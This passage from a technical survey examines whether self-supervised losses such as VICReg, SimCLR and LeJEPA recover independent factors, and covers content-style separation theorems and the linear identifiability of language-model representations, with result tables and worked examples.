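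Mialon and colleagues extend the argument to networks that alternate wide random linear layers with such nonlinearities. They conclude that the variance and covariance terms enforce pairwise independence in the encoder's output.

Their measurements support a weaker conclusion. They computed the average HSIC over pairs of the first ten coordinates on the ImageNet validation set, and the share of pairs that passed an independence test.

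| Method | HSIC | Pairs that passed | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins (decorrelates coordinates across views) | 0.30 | 38% | 67.8% |
| VICReg | 0.39 | 34% | 68.4% |
| SimCLR | 0.40 | 36% | 67.7% |
| DINO (matches a copy of itself) | 0.38 | 35% | 70.4% |
| Training with labels | 0.20 | 33% | 78.1% |

HSIC fell during training with VICReg, but only about a third of the pairs ended up independent by this test. VICReg did no better than SimCLR, which has no covariance term.

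This table compares expanders to show what lowers HSIC and what the drawbacks are. The random expanders received new weights at every training step.

| Expander | HSIC | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 48.6% |
| Random linear, width 512 | 0.49 | 50.0% |
| Random linear, width 16,384 | 0.16 | 54.3% |
| Random network, one layer | 0.06 | 50.9% |
| Random network, three layers | 0.56 | 52.8% |
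| Learned network, one layer | 0.17 | 58.4% |
| Learned network, three layers | 0.30 | 68.4% |

Widening the expander lowered HSIC, as the theory predicts. Adding layers did not help, and the random three-layer network did worse than no expander, even though the theorem applies to it. A wide linear expander, which can only remove correlations, reached nearly the same HSIC as a learned nonlinear layer, so part of the reduction may be ordinary decorrelation. The standard VICReg expander scored 0.30 here and 0.39 in the comparison of methods, so small differences in HSIC mean little.

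Random expanders also lower accuracy by about 14 points or more. Mialon and colleagues argue that the expander has to be trained so that it can satisfy the invariance term by filtering out what differs between the views. They conjecture that a wide trained expander stays close enough to its random starting weights to keep reducing dependence between features.

### Pairwise and mutual independence

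ICA gives a more direct test, because the true sources are known. Mialon and colleagues mixed signals linearly and trained a linear encoder to unmix them. They passed the encoder's output through a random expander and applied the variance and covariance terms to the result, without pairs of views or an invariance term. On six artificial signals, the recovered sources had a correlation of 0.999 with the true ones, compared with 0.807 for removing correlations alone and nearly 1 for FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm. The method failed when the expander was also trained, because the expander could then satisfy the loss without the encoder separating the signals.

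The next test passed each linear mixture through a nonlinear function. With the random expander, the correlation fell to 0.85 on the artificial signals and 0.87 on audio. A method designed to make all the outputs jointly independent reached 0.98 and 0.99. Removing correlations alone reached 0.90 on audio, which was also better than the random expander.

Mialon and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between pairwise and mutual independence. For example, if two fair coin tosses are each recorded as 1 or −1 and a third number is their product, any two of the three numbers are independent, but together they determine the remaining one. Pairwise independence is generally enough to recover independent sources from linear mixtures, but not from nonlinear ones. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues shows that for nonlinear mixtures even mutual independence is not enough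 in general.

The success on linear mixtures may depend on how the weights of the first random layer are drawn, as well as on nonlinearity and width. If the weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as a standard Gaussian, rotating the layer's input has the same effect as drawing new weights. The average loss is then the same for every rotation and cannot be used to identify the sources. Mialon and colleagues instead drew each weight uniformly from an interval. Such weights fill a box and favour the coordinate axes, which may be why the method worked on three and six signals.

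### Contrasting coordinates instead of items

VICReg looks very different from a contrastive loss, but Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, found a close algebraic relation. Write a batch as a matrix K with one row per coordinate and one column per item. A contrastive method penalises similarity between columns, while VICReg penalises similarity between rows. Let L_items be the sum of squared dot products between different columns, and L_coords the same for different rows. Then

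L_coords + Σ (row length)⁴ = L_items + Σ (column length)⁴.

Both sides equal the sum of the squared entries of KKᵀ, which is the same as the sum of the squared entries of KᵀK. In the first view of the worked example, L_coords is 8 and the rows contribute 65, while L_items is 36.75 and the columns contribute 36.25, so both sides equal 73. If all rows have one fixed length and all columns another, minimising either loss minimises the other.

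InfoNCE uses exponentials instead of squares, so the theorem does not cover it exactly. Garrido and colleagues therefore changed VICReg into SimCLR step by step. VICReg reached 68.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a version with exponentials reached 68.0%, and a version that compares items instead of coordinates reached 67.9%. SimCLR reached 66.3% with its original settings and 68.6% with VICReg's larger expander and a tuned temperature and learning rate. Better tuning and a larger expander also raised VICReg's accuracy with 256-dimensional embeddings from 55.9% to 65.0%.

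The earlier gap between the methods thus came mostly from engineering. The duality also does not help to find axes, because rotating all the embeddings together preserves the dot products between items.

### What the variance and covariance terms say about entropy

Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization*, relate VICReg to mutual information. Their starting point is the bound

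I(Z; X′) ≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z|x′)],

where Z is the embedding of one view, X′ is the other view, H is entropy (a measure of how widely the embeddings spread), and q is any model that predicts z from x′. If q is a Gaussian centred on the other view's embedding, its logarithm contains the negative squared distance between the two, which gives the invariance term.

The entropy is hard to compute, so the derivation replaces it with the entropy of a Gaussian with the same covariance matrix C, which is ½ ln det C plus a constant. For two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation r, ½ ln det C equals ½ ln(1 − r²), which is −0.83 at r = 0.9 and rises to 0 as the correlation disappears. Larger variances also raise it. Simplifying this expression further leads to VICReg's variance and covariance terms.

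The derivation assumes that the data form narrow, non-overlapping Gaussian clouds around the training images, and that the network is linear within each cloud. A more serious limitation here is that it replaces the entropy with that of a Gaussian with the same covariance. This is an upper bound, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance, so raising it need not raise the entropy itself. It is also the same for strongly dependent coordinates as for independent ones if their covariance matrices agree.

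### Constraining the whole distribution

Several newer methods close this gap by pushing the embeddings towards a standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent as well as uncorrelated. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *Radial-VCReg*, keep VICReg's terms and add one for the lengths of the embeddings. In d dimensions, the length of a standard Gaussian vector follows the chi distribution, which concentrates near √d. The added term averages

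½|z|² − (d − 1) log |z|

over the batch and subtracts an estimate of the entropy of the lengths. The average alone would push every length to √(d − 1), and the entropy estimate spreads them out.

Kuang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-dimensional cloud of points in the shape of an X. Because the cloud's covariance matrix is already the identity, VICReg's variance and covariance terms left the points where they were, while the added term moved them closer to a Gaussian. They prove that the term makes more distributions Gaussian than whitening alone can, though not all. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the term raised accuracy from 64.2% to 66.0% when the expander had 512 outputs, but only from 68.0% to 68.3% with 2,048. On ImageNet-10, there was no gain with 8,192 outputs.

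LeJEPA replaces both of VICReg's batch conditions with a single regulariser called SIGReg. The name JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a network that learns to predict the embedding of one view from another. SIGReg projects the embeddings onto many random directions a and compares each set of projected values with a standard normal distribution:

∫ w(t) |φ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² dt, with φ(t) = (1/n) Σₖ exp(i t a·zₖ).

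Here φ is the characteristic function of the projected batch, exp(−t²/2) is that of a standard normal, and the weight w keeps the integral finite. If the projections are standard normal in every direction, the distribution is a standard Gaussian. For the four corners of the square, the projections along a side are ±0.87, so φ(2) = cos(1.73) = −0.16, while a standard normal gives exp(−2) = 0.14. SIGReg therefore penalises this batch, although VICReg's loss on it is zero.

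Balestriero and LeCun chose the Gaussian to reduce error on later tasks. Suppose two coordinates have a total variance of 2. The error variance of an ordinary regression on them is proportional to the sum of their inverse variances. That sum is 2 if the coordinates vary equally and 2.67 if their variances are 1.5 and 0.5. Balestriero and LeCun extend this kind of argument to nearest-neighbour and kernel methods, for which the isotropic Gaussian gives the smallest average bias. These results concern unknown tasks in general and do not show that the coordinates correspond to factors of variation.

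*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) showed that SIGReg enforces its target only weakly in practice. Das and Chaudhari optimised batches of 256 embeddings with 64 coordinates to satisfy SIGReg while confining the embeddings to a 48-dimensional subspace. All these batches passed as Gaussian, as did 90% of the batches confined to 32 dimensions. Using more random directions did not help, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 was enough to detect the 48-dimensional case.

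The reason is sampling noise. For such a subspace, the true variance differs between random directions, with a variance of about 0.010 across directions. Estimating each direction's variance from 256 samples adds noise with a variance of about 0.008, which is too close to 0.010 to tell the real differences from the noise. With 1,024 samples, the noise variance falls to 0.002.

Das and Chaudhari also found that trained LeJEPA embeddings are not isotropic. The invariance term gives ambiguous images shorter embeddings because this brings their views closer together, but a standard Gaussian requires length and direction to be independent. On ImageNet-100, SIGReg reached 78.9% accuracy, and a regulariser that controlled lengths, directions and their independence reached 80.0%. Dropping the independence condition, which gives up the full Gaussian target, raised this to 81.0%. A refined version,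 PolarReg, exceeded the final ImageNet accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants by 1.8 points.

### What these losses can provably recover

Making the embeddings Gaussian does not by itself recover the factors, because a nonlinear code can also have a Gaussian distribution. The pairs have to rule such codes out. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, assume independent standard Gaussian factors z and pairs of the form

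z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. The encoder has as many outputs as there are factors. If these outputs have an identity covariance matrix, the lowest possible invariance loss occurs exactly when the encoder recovers the factors up to a rotation.

The proof uses Hermite polynomials to split each output into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. A part of degree k has correlation ρᵏ between the views. For ρ = 0.9, a linear output has correlation 0.9 and a purely quadratic output has correlation 0.81. An output whose variance is half linear and half quadratic has correlation 0.855. With the variance fixed, a higher correlation means a smaller distance between views, so any nonlinearity raises the loss.

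This proof uses only the identity covariance, so the result applies to an idealised VICReg as well as to LeJEPA, apart from a constant shift that VICReg's loss ignores. But the result is about the vector the loss acts on. In VICReg that vector is the embedding, which researchers discard along with the expander.

Klindt and colleagues also prove the converse result that, among independent factors that change by additive noise and keep the same distribution in both views, only Gaussian factors guarantee linear recovery in this way. Linear ICA, by contrast, cannot separate Gaussian factors. The two results are consistent because the new theorem recovers the factors only up to a rotation, which can leave them mixed.

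In simulations with between 2 and 2,048 factors, SIGReg and VICReg both had a linear R² above 0.999. InfoNCE with a fixed kernel width had an R² of 0.65 for 64 factors, lower than the 0.74 from a regression on the raw observations. With 4,096 factors and batches of 256, R² fell to about 0.66 for SIGReg and 0.65 for VICReg. Larger batches restored SIGReg's R², which shows that estimating a high-dimensional covariance can require many samples. The encoder had the same architecture as the generator in these tests, which favoured all three losses.

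The test on images of a simulated two-joint robot arm was less favourable. R² reached 0.95 when the joint angles followed the assumed Gaussian process, but overall R² never exceeded 0.5 when the pairs came from a trained controller's movements. The true factors are unknown for photographs, so the team tested whether linear probes could detect annotated properties from ImageNet-X. Average accuracy was 67.7% for LeJEPA, 65.6% for DINOv2, 58.9% for DINO and 55.5% for raw pixels. This is at most indirect evidence that the true factors were recovered, since linear probes can also do well on a code that mixes them.

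*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theorem to other distributions, provided the embeddings have the same distribution as the factors and the factors' coordinates are the slowest-changing functions of the process. The encoder then recovers the factors up to a rotation that maps the set of possible factor values to itself. This can be much more informative than recovering them up to an arbitrary rotation. For example, if the factors are two independent angles, each represented as a point on its own circle, the only rotations that preserve the set turn or reflect each circle separately or swap the two, so each angle gets its own block of coordinates. But the set's shape must be known in advance to use it as the target for the embeddings.

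For Gaussian factors, no condition on the distribution of the embeddings can determine the rotation. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) instead uses how the factors affect the observation. After training, the method searches for the rotation whose coordinates affect the fewest observed variables in total, measured by the number of non-zero entries in the matrix of derivatives ∂x/∂z. For example, if one factor affects the left half of an image and another the right half, rotating the two by 45 degrees gives coordinates that each affect the whole image.

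The sparsest rotation provably recovers every factor, up to order and sign, if no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables and if their effects do not cancel. The sets may overlap, and one may contain the other. The method needs no labels and can start from an encoder that has already recovered the factors up to a rotation. It cannot separate factors that affect exactly the same variables, such as the brightness and colour of a light that illuminates every pixel.

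## How does the choice of paired views decide which factors are separated?

Most of the recovery theorems for contrastive losses do not apply when some factors stay fixed within every pair, as in augmented photographs. For such pairs, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that training can separate the factors the two views share (content) from those that may change (style), even when the factors depend on one another.

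### Separating content from style as a block

Let c be the n_c content factors and s the style factors. The two views are x = g(c, s) and x̃ = g(c, s̃), where g is again the generator. In each pair, s̃ is s with a random subset of its factors changed. Content may influence style, as when an animal's species affects its colour, but style cannot influence content, because changing the style would then change the content.

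The theorems assume a smooth, invertible generator and a distribution in which all combinations of factor values can occur. Every style factor must have some chance of changing, and the factors that change must be able to take any values close to their old ones. The number of content factors must also be known.

The first theorem covers invertible encoders, which have as many outputs as there are factors. Training aligns only the first n_c outputs, written f_c, by minimising

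E|f_c(x) − f_c(x̃)|².

At the minimum, f_c is an invertible function of the content and does not depend on the style.

Style cannot enter the aligned block of an optimal encoder. The inverse of the generator brings this loss to zero, so any optimal encoder must give both views the same f_c in practically every pair. Suppose hue is content and position is style, and one of the aligned outputs still depends on position. Because the encoder is smooth, that output steadily rises or falls over some small interval of positions. If one view's position lies in the upper half of the interval and the other's in the lower half, the two views get different outputs. Such pairs have a positive probability, so the loss is above zero and the encoder is not optimal. The block also keeps all the content, because an invertible encoder preserves all information and the remaining outputs only have room for the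 style.

Practitioners rarely use invertible encoders. The second theorem allows any smooth encoder with exactly n_c outputs between 0 and 1, and adds an entropy term H to prevent collapse:

E|f(x) − f(x̃)|² − H(f(x)).

The entropy reaches its maximum, zero, when the outputs fill the unit cube evenly. An encoder can achieve this using only the content, by applying the rank construction from nonlinear ICA to each content factor in turn, so both terms of the loss can be optimal at the same time. Every optimal encoder therefore aligns the views perfectly, which means that its output cannot depend on style. The encoder is then a smooth function of the content alone, and such a function must be invertible if its outputs fill the cube evenly. InfoNCE approximates this loss when there are many negatives, so the theorem gives an idealised account of what SimCLR learns from augmented images.

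Neither theorem guarantees that the content factors are separated from one another. Any invertible transformation that keeps the outputs evenly spread leaves the loss unchanged, so the block can thoroughly mix factors such as an object's shape and size.

Only half of the argument applies to VICReg. An embedding with zero invariance loss cannot contain style, regardless of the other terms. But the variance and covariance terms do not guarantee that it contains all the content. If c₁ and c₂ are independent standard Gaussian content factors, the embedding (c₁, (c₁² − 1)/√2) has variance 1 in each coordinate and no covariance. VICReg's loss is practically zero, although the embedding contains no information about c₂.

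### Why a content code can still predict style

To test the second theorem, von Kügelgen and colleagues passed five content and five style factors through a random network and trained an encoder with five outputs using InfoNCE. They then predicted the factors from those outputs with a nonlinear regression.

| Chance of each style factor changing | Dependence within content and within style | Content influences style | Content R² | Style R² |
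|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | no | no | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | yes | no | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | yes | yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The style R² of 0.80 is consistent with the theorem, because a code that contains only content can still predict style when style depends on content. For example, if s = 2c + noise, where c and the noise each have variance 1, then c accounts for four fifths of the variance of s, so a code that contains only content would have a style R² of 0.80. In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) reran the simulation with only the influence of content on style switched on and got a style R² of 0.79.

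Content and style are independent in the third row, so the 0.37 there must come from style in the code. This is probably because the content factors are correlated, so three outputs were almost enough to encode all five, which left room for style. The theorem rules out any style in the code at the optimum, so the trained encoder must not have reached it.

Spare outputs cause the same problem more generally. Suppose an encoder has already encoded all the content and adds an independent style factor s to an unused output, scaled by a small number a. With a Gaussian score and a weight λ on the alignment term, the loss changes by about

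a² [λ E(s − s̃)² − E(s − s⁻)²],

where s⁻ is the style of an unrelated item. If the mean squared difference is 1 within pairs and 3 between unrelated items, adding the style lowers the loss for λ = 1 but raises it once λ exceeds 3.

Eastwood and colleagues use this kind of adjustment to remove style, increasing λ during training until the two views have almost the same embedding. They tested it on coloured dSprites images, with an object's shape as the content and its colour, scale, orientation and position as the style. The embedding predicted shape perfectly in every run, so the table shows only the average R² for the style factors.

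| Loss | Weight λ | Weak augmentations | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | standard | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| SimCLR | increased | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| VICReg | standard | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| VICReg | increased | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

With the standard weights, both losses left much of the style in the embeddings. Increasing λ removed most of it, although VICReg's embedding still predicted scale with an R² of about 0.5 under medium and strong augmentations.

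### Image edits rarely change just one factor

The theorems describe pairs in terms of factors, but practitioners usually make pairs by editing pixels. To compare the two approaches, von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, which extends the 3DIdent dataset to seven object classes and dependent factors. For example, a hare's hue tends to be close to that of its surroundings. They trained a ResNet-18 with eight outputs on pairs made either by editing an image or by re-rendering the scene with some factors changed. The table shows a linear classifier's accuracy for the object's class and R² for the other factors.

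| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit: small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Edit: colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Edit: small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Edit: image rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Rendered: new positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
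| Rendered: new hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Rendered: new rotations | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.28 |

The class never changes within a pair, so by the theorem it should always be part of the content. The encoder did keep it whenever the team changed the factors directly. With small crops alone, however, class accuracy was 0.14, which is chance level for seven classes. The encoder had learned little except the background hue, an easy way to match two crops of the same picture. Colour distortion alone removes that shortcut but leaves others, and class accuracy reached only 0.42. With crops and colour distortion together, it reached 1.00.

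The team concludes from these results that it is hard to design image edits that hold a chosen factor fixed. Turning the whole image moves the object as well as rotating it. Colour distortion produces combinations of colours that no scene in the dataset contains, so the edited images have factors that the model does not include. Edits also tend to change several factors in a linked way, whereas the theorem requires that the style factors that change can freely take any nearby values.

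The team also concludes that crops and colour distortion together isolate class as the only content. The table does not support this, since the same code predicted the spotlight's position with an R² of 0.93, which class cannot explain because position is independent of it. When the views were rendered with new positions and hues instead, the R² for position was only 0.07, which shows that small crops do not act like a real change of position.

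Barlow Twins showed a similar pattern. Class accuracy was 0.15 with small crops, 0.48 with colour distortion and 0.81 with both. With SimCLR, the encoder's final output sometimes lacked content that the previous layer still had. In the pairs with new hues, one coordinate of the object's position could be predicted with an R² of 0.15 from the output and 0.88 from the layer before it. This is a reason to use the representation from before the projector even when only the content matters.

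### Keeping style in separate spaces

Eastwood and colleagues learn one embedding space for content and one for each of M types of augmentation, since a later task may need the style. The spaces share an encoder, but each has its own projector.

Each kind of pair trains its own space to be invariant to whatever differs between the two views. With colour changes and rotations, for example, there are three kinds of pair. In the first, the views receive independent colour changes and independent rotations, so they share only content. In the second, they receive the same colour change but different rotations, so they also share colour. In the third, they share rotation but not colour. The colour space is trained on the second kind, so it must be invariant to rotation but may encode colour.

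The complete loss is

Σₘ λₘ · invariance(space m) + ent(all spaces together) + ent(space 0),

where m runs from 0 to M, space 0 is the content space, and ent is the part of SimCLR's or VICReg's loss that prevents collapse by spreading out the embeddings. Content is the same in every kind of pair, so invariance alone would allow each style space to hold another copy of it. The joint term discourages such copies. The last term makes sure that the content space itself holds the content, which could otherwise be scattered over all the spaces.

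The corresponding theorem recovers the content as a block and each style factor in its own space, up to an invertible function. By the earlier argument, the output of space m can only depend on the content and style factor m. At the optimum, the embeddings fill the joint space evenly, so this output is also statistically independent of the content. If the space has one coordinate, this is possible only if the encoder does not use the content to compute the output. With two or more coordinates, the encoder could apply a different rotation for each value of the content and still produce an output independent of it, so the theorem allows only one style factor per space.

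The proof also requires the content and the augmented style factors to be independent. Replacing the original colour with a random one makes them independent, but shifting it slightly usually does not. Without independence, recovering the style factors themselves seems infeasible. Eastwood and colleagues conjecture that the method would instead recover the part of the style that the content does not determine.

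To test the method on photographs, they trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with two style spaces, one for spatial changes (crops and flips) and one for changes of appearance, such as colour and blur. The table gives ImageNet accuracy and the average score on 13 other tasks, including recognising textures and locating birds.

| Training | ImageNet, after projector | Other tasks, after projector | ImageNet, before projector | Other tasks, before projector |
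|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 56.5 | 47.9 | 68.1 | 68.9 |
| SimCLR, then several spaces | 57.8 | 48.8 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
| Several spaces from the start | 49.0 | 50.6 | 61.7 | 62.6 |
| VICReg | 55.7 | 45.0 | 67.2 | 68.4 |
| VICReg, then several spaces | 55.3 | 47.3 | 66.9 | 68.5 |

The extra spaces improved results on other tasks when the features were taken after the projector. Before the projector, where the features are far better, fine-tuning gained only 0.1 points. Training with several spaces from the start lost more than six points there, and with VICReg it was too unstable to report. The ImageNet scores also do not measure whether each style space contained only its own factor, which would test the theorem directly.

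### Pairs from two kinds of data

A photograph and its caption are also a positive pair, although different processes generate them. Daunhawer and colleagues model them as

x₁ = g₁(c, s, m₁) and x₂ = g₂(c, s̃, m₂),

where m₁ contains factors that affect only the image, such as the lighting, and m₂ contains factors that affect only the text, such as the phrasing. Each kind of data has its own encoder. The theorem again recovers the content as a block, in both encoders, under much the same assumptions. An image encoder that used m₁ could not match the caption's code, because the caption has no information about m₁.

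In simulations, R² was between 0.95 and 1.00 for content and 0.00 throughout for the factors specific to one kind of data. A harder test paired rendered scenes with short descriptions. Object shape and position always matched between image and text, but the colour name matched only loosely. With enough outputs, the encoders captured shape and position well and kept some of the colour. The image encoder mostly discarded rotation, lighting and background. The text encoder should have discarded the phrasing, but a classifier could still identify a text's phrase type, out of five, with 48–80% accuracy. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to the phrase type being discrete, while the theorem assumes continuous factors.

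This result means that what counts as content depends partly on the caption. If captions never mention the background, training on them does not push an encoder to represent it, even if a later task depends on it.

### Factors that only one group has

Sometimes the factor of interest distinguishes two datasets, such as brain scans of patients and of healthy people. In *Separating Common from Salient Patterns with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Louiset, Duchesnay and colleagues (2024) aim to put everything that varies in both groups into a common code, and everything that varies only among the patients into a salient code. The only label is each item's group.

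For a healthy scan x and a patient's scan y, their method, SepCLR, maximises

λ₁ [I(x; common) + I(y; common)] + λ₂ I(y; salient).

Two constraints apply. The salient code must be the same fixed vector for all healthy scans, and the two codes must share no information. Simply minimising the information they share,

I(common; salient) = H(common) + H(salient) − H(both),

could have the unwanted effect of erasing information from each code, since that lowers the first two terms. SepCLR instead maximises the joint entropy H(both).

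The clearest test used small photographs as the first group and photographs with a digit drawn on top as the second. A linear classifier identified the digit from the salient code 96.2% of the time and from the common code 11.0% of the time, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. For the object in the photograph, accuracy was 10.4% from the salient code and 73.2% from the common code. Without the joint-entropy term, the classifier identified the digit from the common code 94.4% of the time, so training on two groups is not enough to keep digit information out of the common code.

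The separation was less clean on medical data. In brain scans, the salient code distinguished patients with schizophrenia from healthy people with 79.9% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for the common code. But it also predicted a person's sex with 70.9% accuracy, close to the 76.5% for the common code, where that information belongs. Louiset and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no identifiability guarantee. Even when the two codes separate well, either one may be missing some of the true factors in its group.

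### From content and style to degrees of stability

Real pairs seldom share a factor exactly, so a strict division into content and style can be too coarse. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, rank features by how predictable they are across views. For any function φ of one view, they define

(Tφ)(x) = E[φ(second view) | first view = x].

If a feature φ satisfies Tφ = λφ, then λ is its correlation between the two views. Luthra and colleagues study an idealised objective related to VICReg, which maximises agreement between views while requiring the r outputs to have identity covariance. The best encoder for this objective keeps the r features with the highest λ, up to a rotation.

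Suppose two independent Gaussian factors, *a* and *b*, have correlations of 0.9 and 0.6 between views. As in the analysis of LeJEPA, functions of *a* of degree 1, 2, 3 and 4 have correlations of 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66. An encoder with four outputs would therefore use all four for *a*, and would need a fifth to represent *b*. Choosing pairs that differ less in *b* could reverse this order without changing the loss function.

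When the two views share content exactly, every function of the content has λ = 1. If the content is continuous, no finite number of outputs can hold all these functions. The loss is the same whichever ones are kept, which is why the embedding (c₁, (c₁² − 1)/√2) could omit c₂. The theorem excludes these ties by requiring the last feature kept to be strictly more stable than the first one left out.

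To measure how well the encoder preserves a yes-or-no property, we code the property as Y = ±1 and let η(x) be its expected value given the image x. The captured energy B is the sum of the squared correlations E[ηψⱼ]² over the features ψⱼ that the encoder keeps. In the example, the property "b is positive" has B = 0 with four outputs and B = 2/π ≈ 0.64 with five. The remaining 36% lies in less stable functions of b. A threshold on the fifth feature would still classify the property perfectly, because B measures squared error, not the best possible accuracy.

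Luthra and colleagues tested the theory on the 40 annotated attributes of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. With a moderate number of outputs, B came close to 1 for the most recoverable attributes, but the average over all 40 was lower. They then estimated the stable features from pairs without attribute labels and computed B from those features. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, including VICReg, the median difference between this B and the directly measured B was below 0.05. Agreement was even closer for networks trained on CelebA, but this is weaker evidence because the estimated features spanned almost the whole output space.

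The theory also predicts that well-preserved properties have nearly perpendicular directions. For two uncorrelated properties that the image fully determines, each with B = 0.9, the cosine of the angle between their directions is at most 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so they are at least 83 degrees apart. On CelebA, sets of three attributes with higher B had less overlap between their directions. The prediction is also consistent with the nearly perpendicular speaker and phone subspaces in speech models, although the theorem covers only binary properties that are true half the time.

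## How much is already separated inside a language model?

Next-token prediction shapes a language model's activations before a method for separating concepts is applied to them. How much separation is left for the method to do depends on how far this training has already separated the concepts.

### Next-token prediction and the CPC score

A language model turns the context x, meaning the text so far, into a final-layer vector f(x). It also stores an output vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The model's probability that y comes next is the softmax

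p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. CPC's loss has the same form, with exp(zᵀWc) as the score. Both scores are log-bilinear, which means that the logarithm of the score is linear in the context's vector and also linear in the candidate's vector.

CPC and language models compare the correct answer with different sets of candidates. CPC usually draws its negatives in proportion to how common they are, so its best score is proportional to p(y|x)/p(y). A language model compares all tokens, which is like drawing negatives uniformly, so its best score is proportional to p(y|x). Suppose "the" makes up 5% of all text and 10% of the continuations of some context, while "quark" makes up 0.001% of all text and 1% of those continuations. The best softmax score for "the" is ten times the score for "quark". With InfoNCE, CPC's loss, the best score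 for "quark" is 500 times the score for "the", because the ratios p(y|x)/p(y) are 1,000 and 2.

The logs of the two scores differ by log p(y), which is fixed for each token. A language model can store log p(y) in one coordinate of g(y) and keep the matching coordinate of f(x) at 1. The rest of f(x) can then be the same under either loss.

*A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* (Kong, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2019) shows that InfoNCE becomes the usual cross-entropy loss when the candidates are the whole vocabulary and all tokens are equally common. The paper derives the link for Skip-gram, an early method for learning word vectors, and for BERT and XLNet, which predict missing words from the rest of a sentence. It states without a derivation that the link extends to GPT-2.

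Some tokens are much more common than others, so CPC's estimate of the mutual information, log N − L, can be too high when N is the vocabulary size. A valid lower bound is H(Y) − L, where H(Y) is the entropy of the overall token frequencies, because the loss L can't fall below the entropy of the next token given the context. Lowering the loss therefore still raises a lower bound on the mutual information. But as with CPC, the amount of information doesn't determine how that information is arranged in the vector.

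### What identical predictions determine

As with CPC, any invertible linear map of the context's vector leaves every prediction unchanged if the output vectors g(y) undo it.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that this is the only freedom left under a diversity condition. Take two models with identical predictions and vectors of the same dimension M. In the ratio of the probabilities of two tokens a and b, the sum over the vocabulary cancels, so

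(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).

Now choose M pairs of tokens and make the differences between their output vectors the columns of two matrices, L and L′. This gives Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x),

with the same matrix for every context. The diversity condition is that such pairs exist. It requires at least M + 1 tokens, which is easy to satisfy for GPT-2, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of roughly a thousand coordinates.

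The theorem compares two models with each other, not with the true factors behind the text, and it covers only the final-layer vector f(x). Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, at the last layer and three earlier ones. The models were most alike, up to a linear map, at the last layer. For CPC networks trained on small photographs, this similarity grew with more training, more data and larger networks.

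Trained models never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that the KL divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small while no linear map relates their vectors. Suppose one model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, and another swaps the last two. The KL divergence is less than 0.002 nats, but the log ratio of the last two probabilities is 2.2 in one model and −2.2 in the other. The proof by Roeder and colleagues relies on such log ratios. Nielsen and colleagues also found image classifiers that performed about equally well but had clearly different representations, although wider networks tended to have more similar representations on artificial data.

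### Which linear properties all equivalent models share

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models' vectors to have different numbers of dimensions. For example, if the differences between output vectors span only a plane in a three-dimensional space, the part of f(x) perpendicular to the plane never affects a prediction, so two models that make the same predictions can differ arbitrarily in that part. The paper proves that two models make the same predictions exactly when invertible linear maps relate the parts of f and g that do affect predictions, in a way that preserves their dot products.

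This determines which regularities the models must share. For example, the difference between the output vectors of "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part that affects predictions, this is equivalent to a statement about probabilities alone:

log [p(easy|x) / p(easiest|x)] = β · log [p(lucky|x) / p(luckiest|x)] for every context x,

with a fixed non-zero β. Either all models with those predictions have this property or none do. The same goes for certain linear probes, such as one that reads from a text's vector how the model would answer the question of whether the text is in English.

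Angles and coordinates may differ between the models, since a linear map can change both. The theorem also requires the models to have the same vocabulary and make exactly equal predictions. Marconato and colleagues note that no model with a softmax output can exactly fit data in which some sequences never occur, because a softmax gives every sequence a nonzero probability.

### From predictions to concepts

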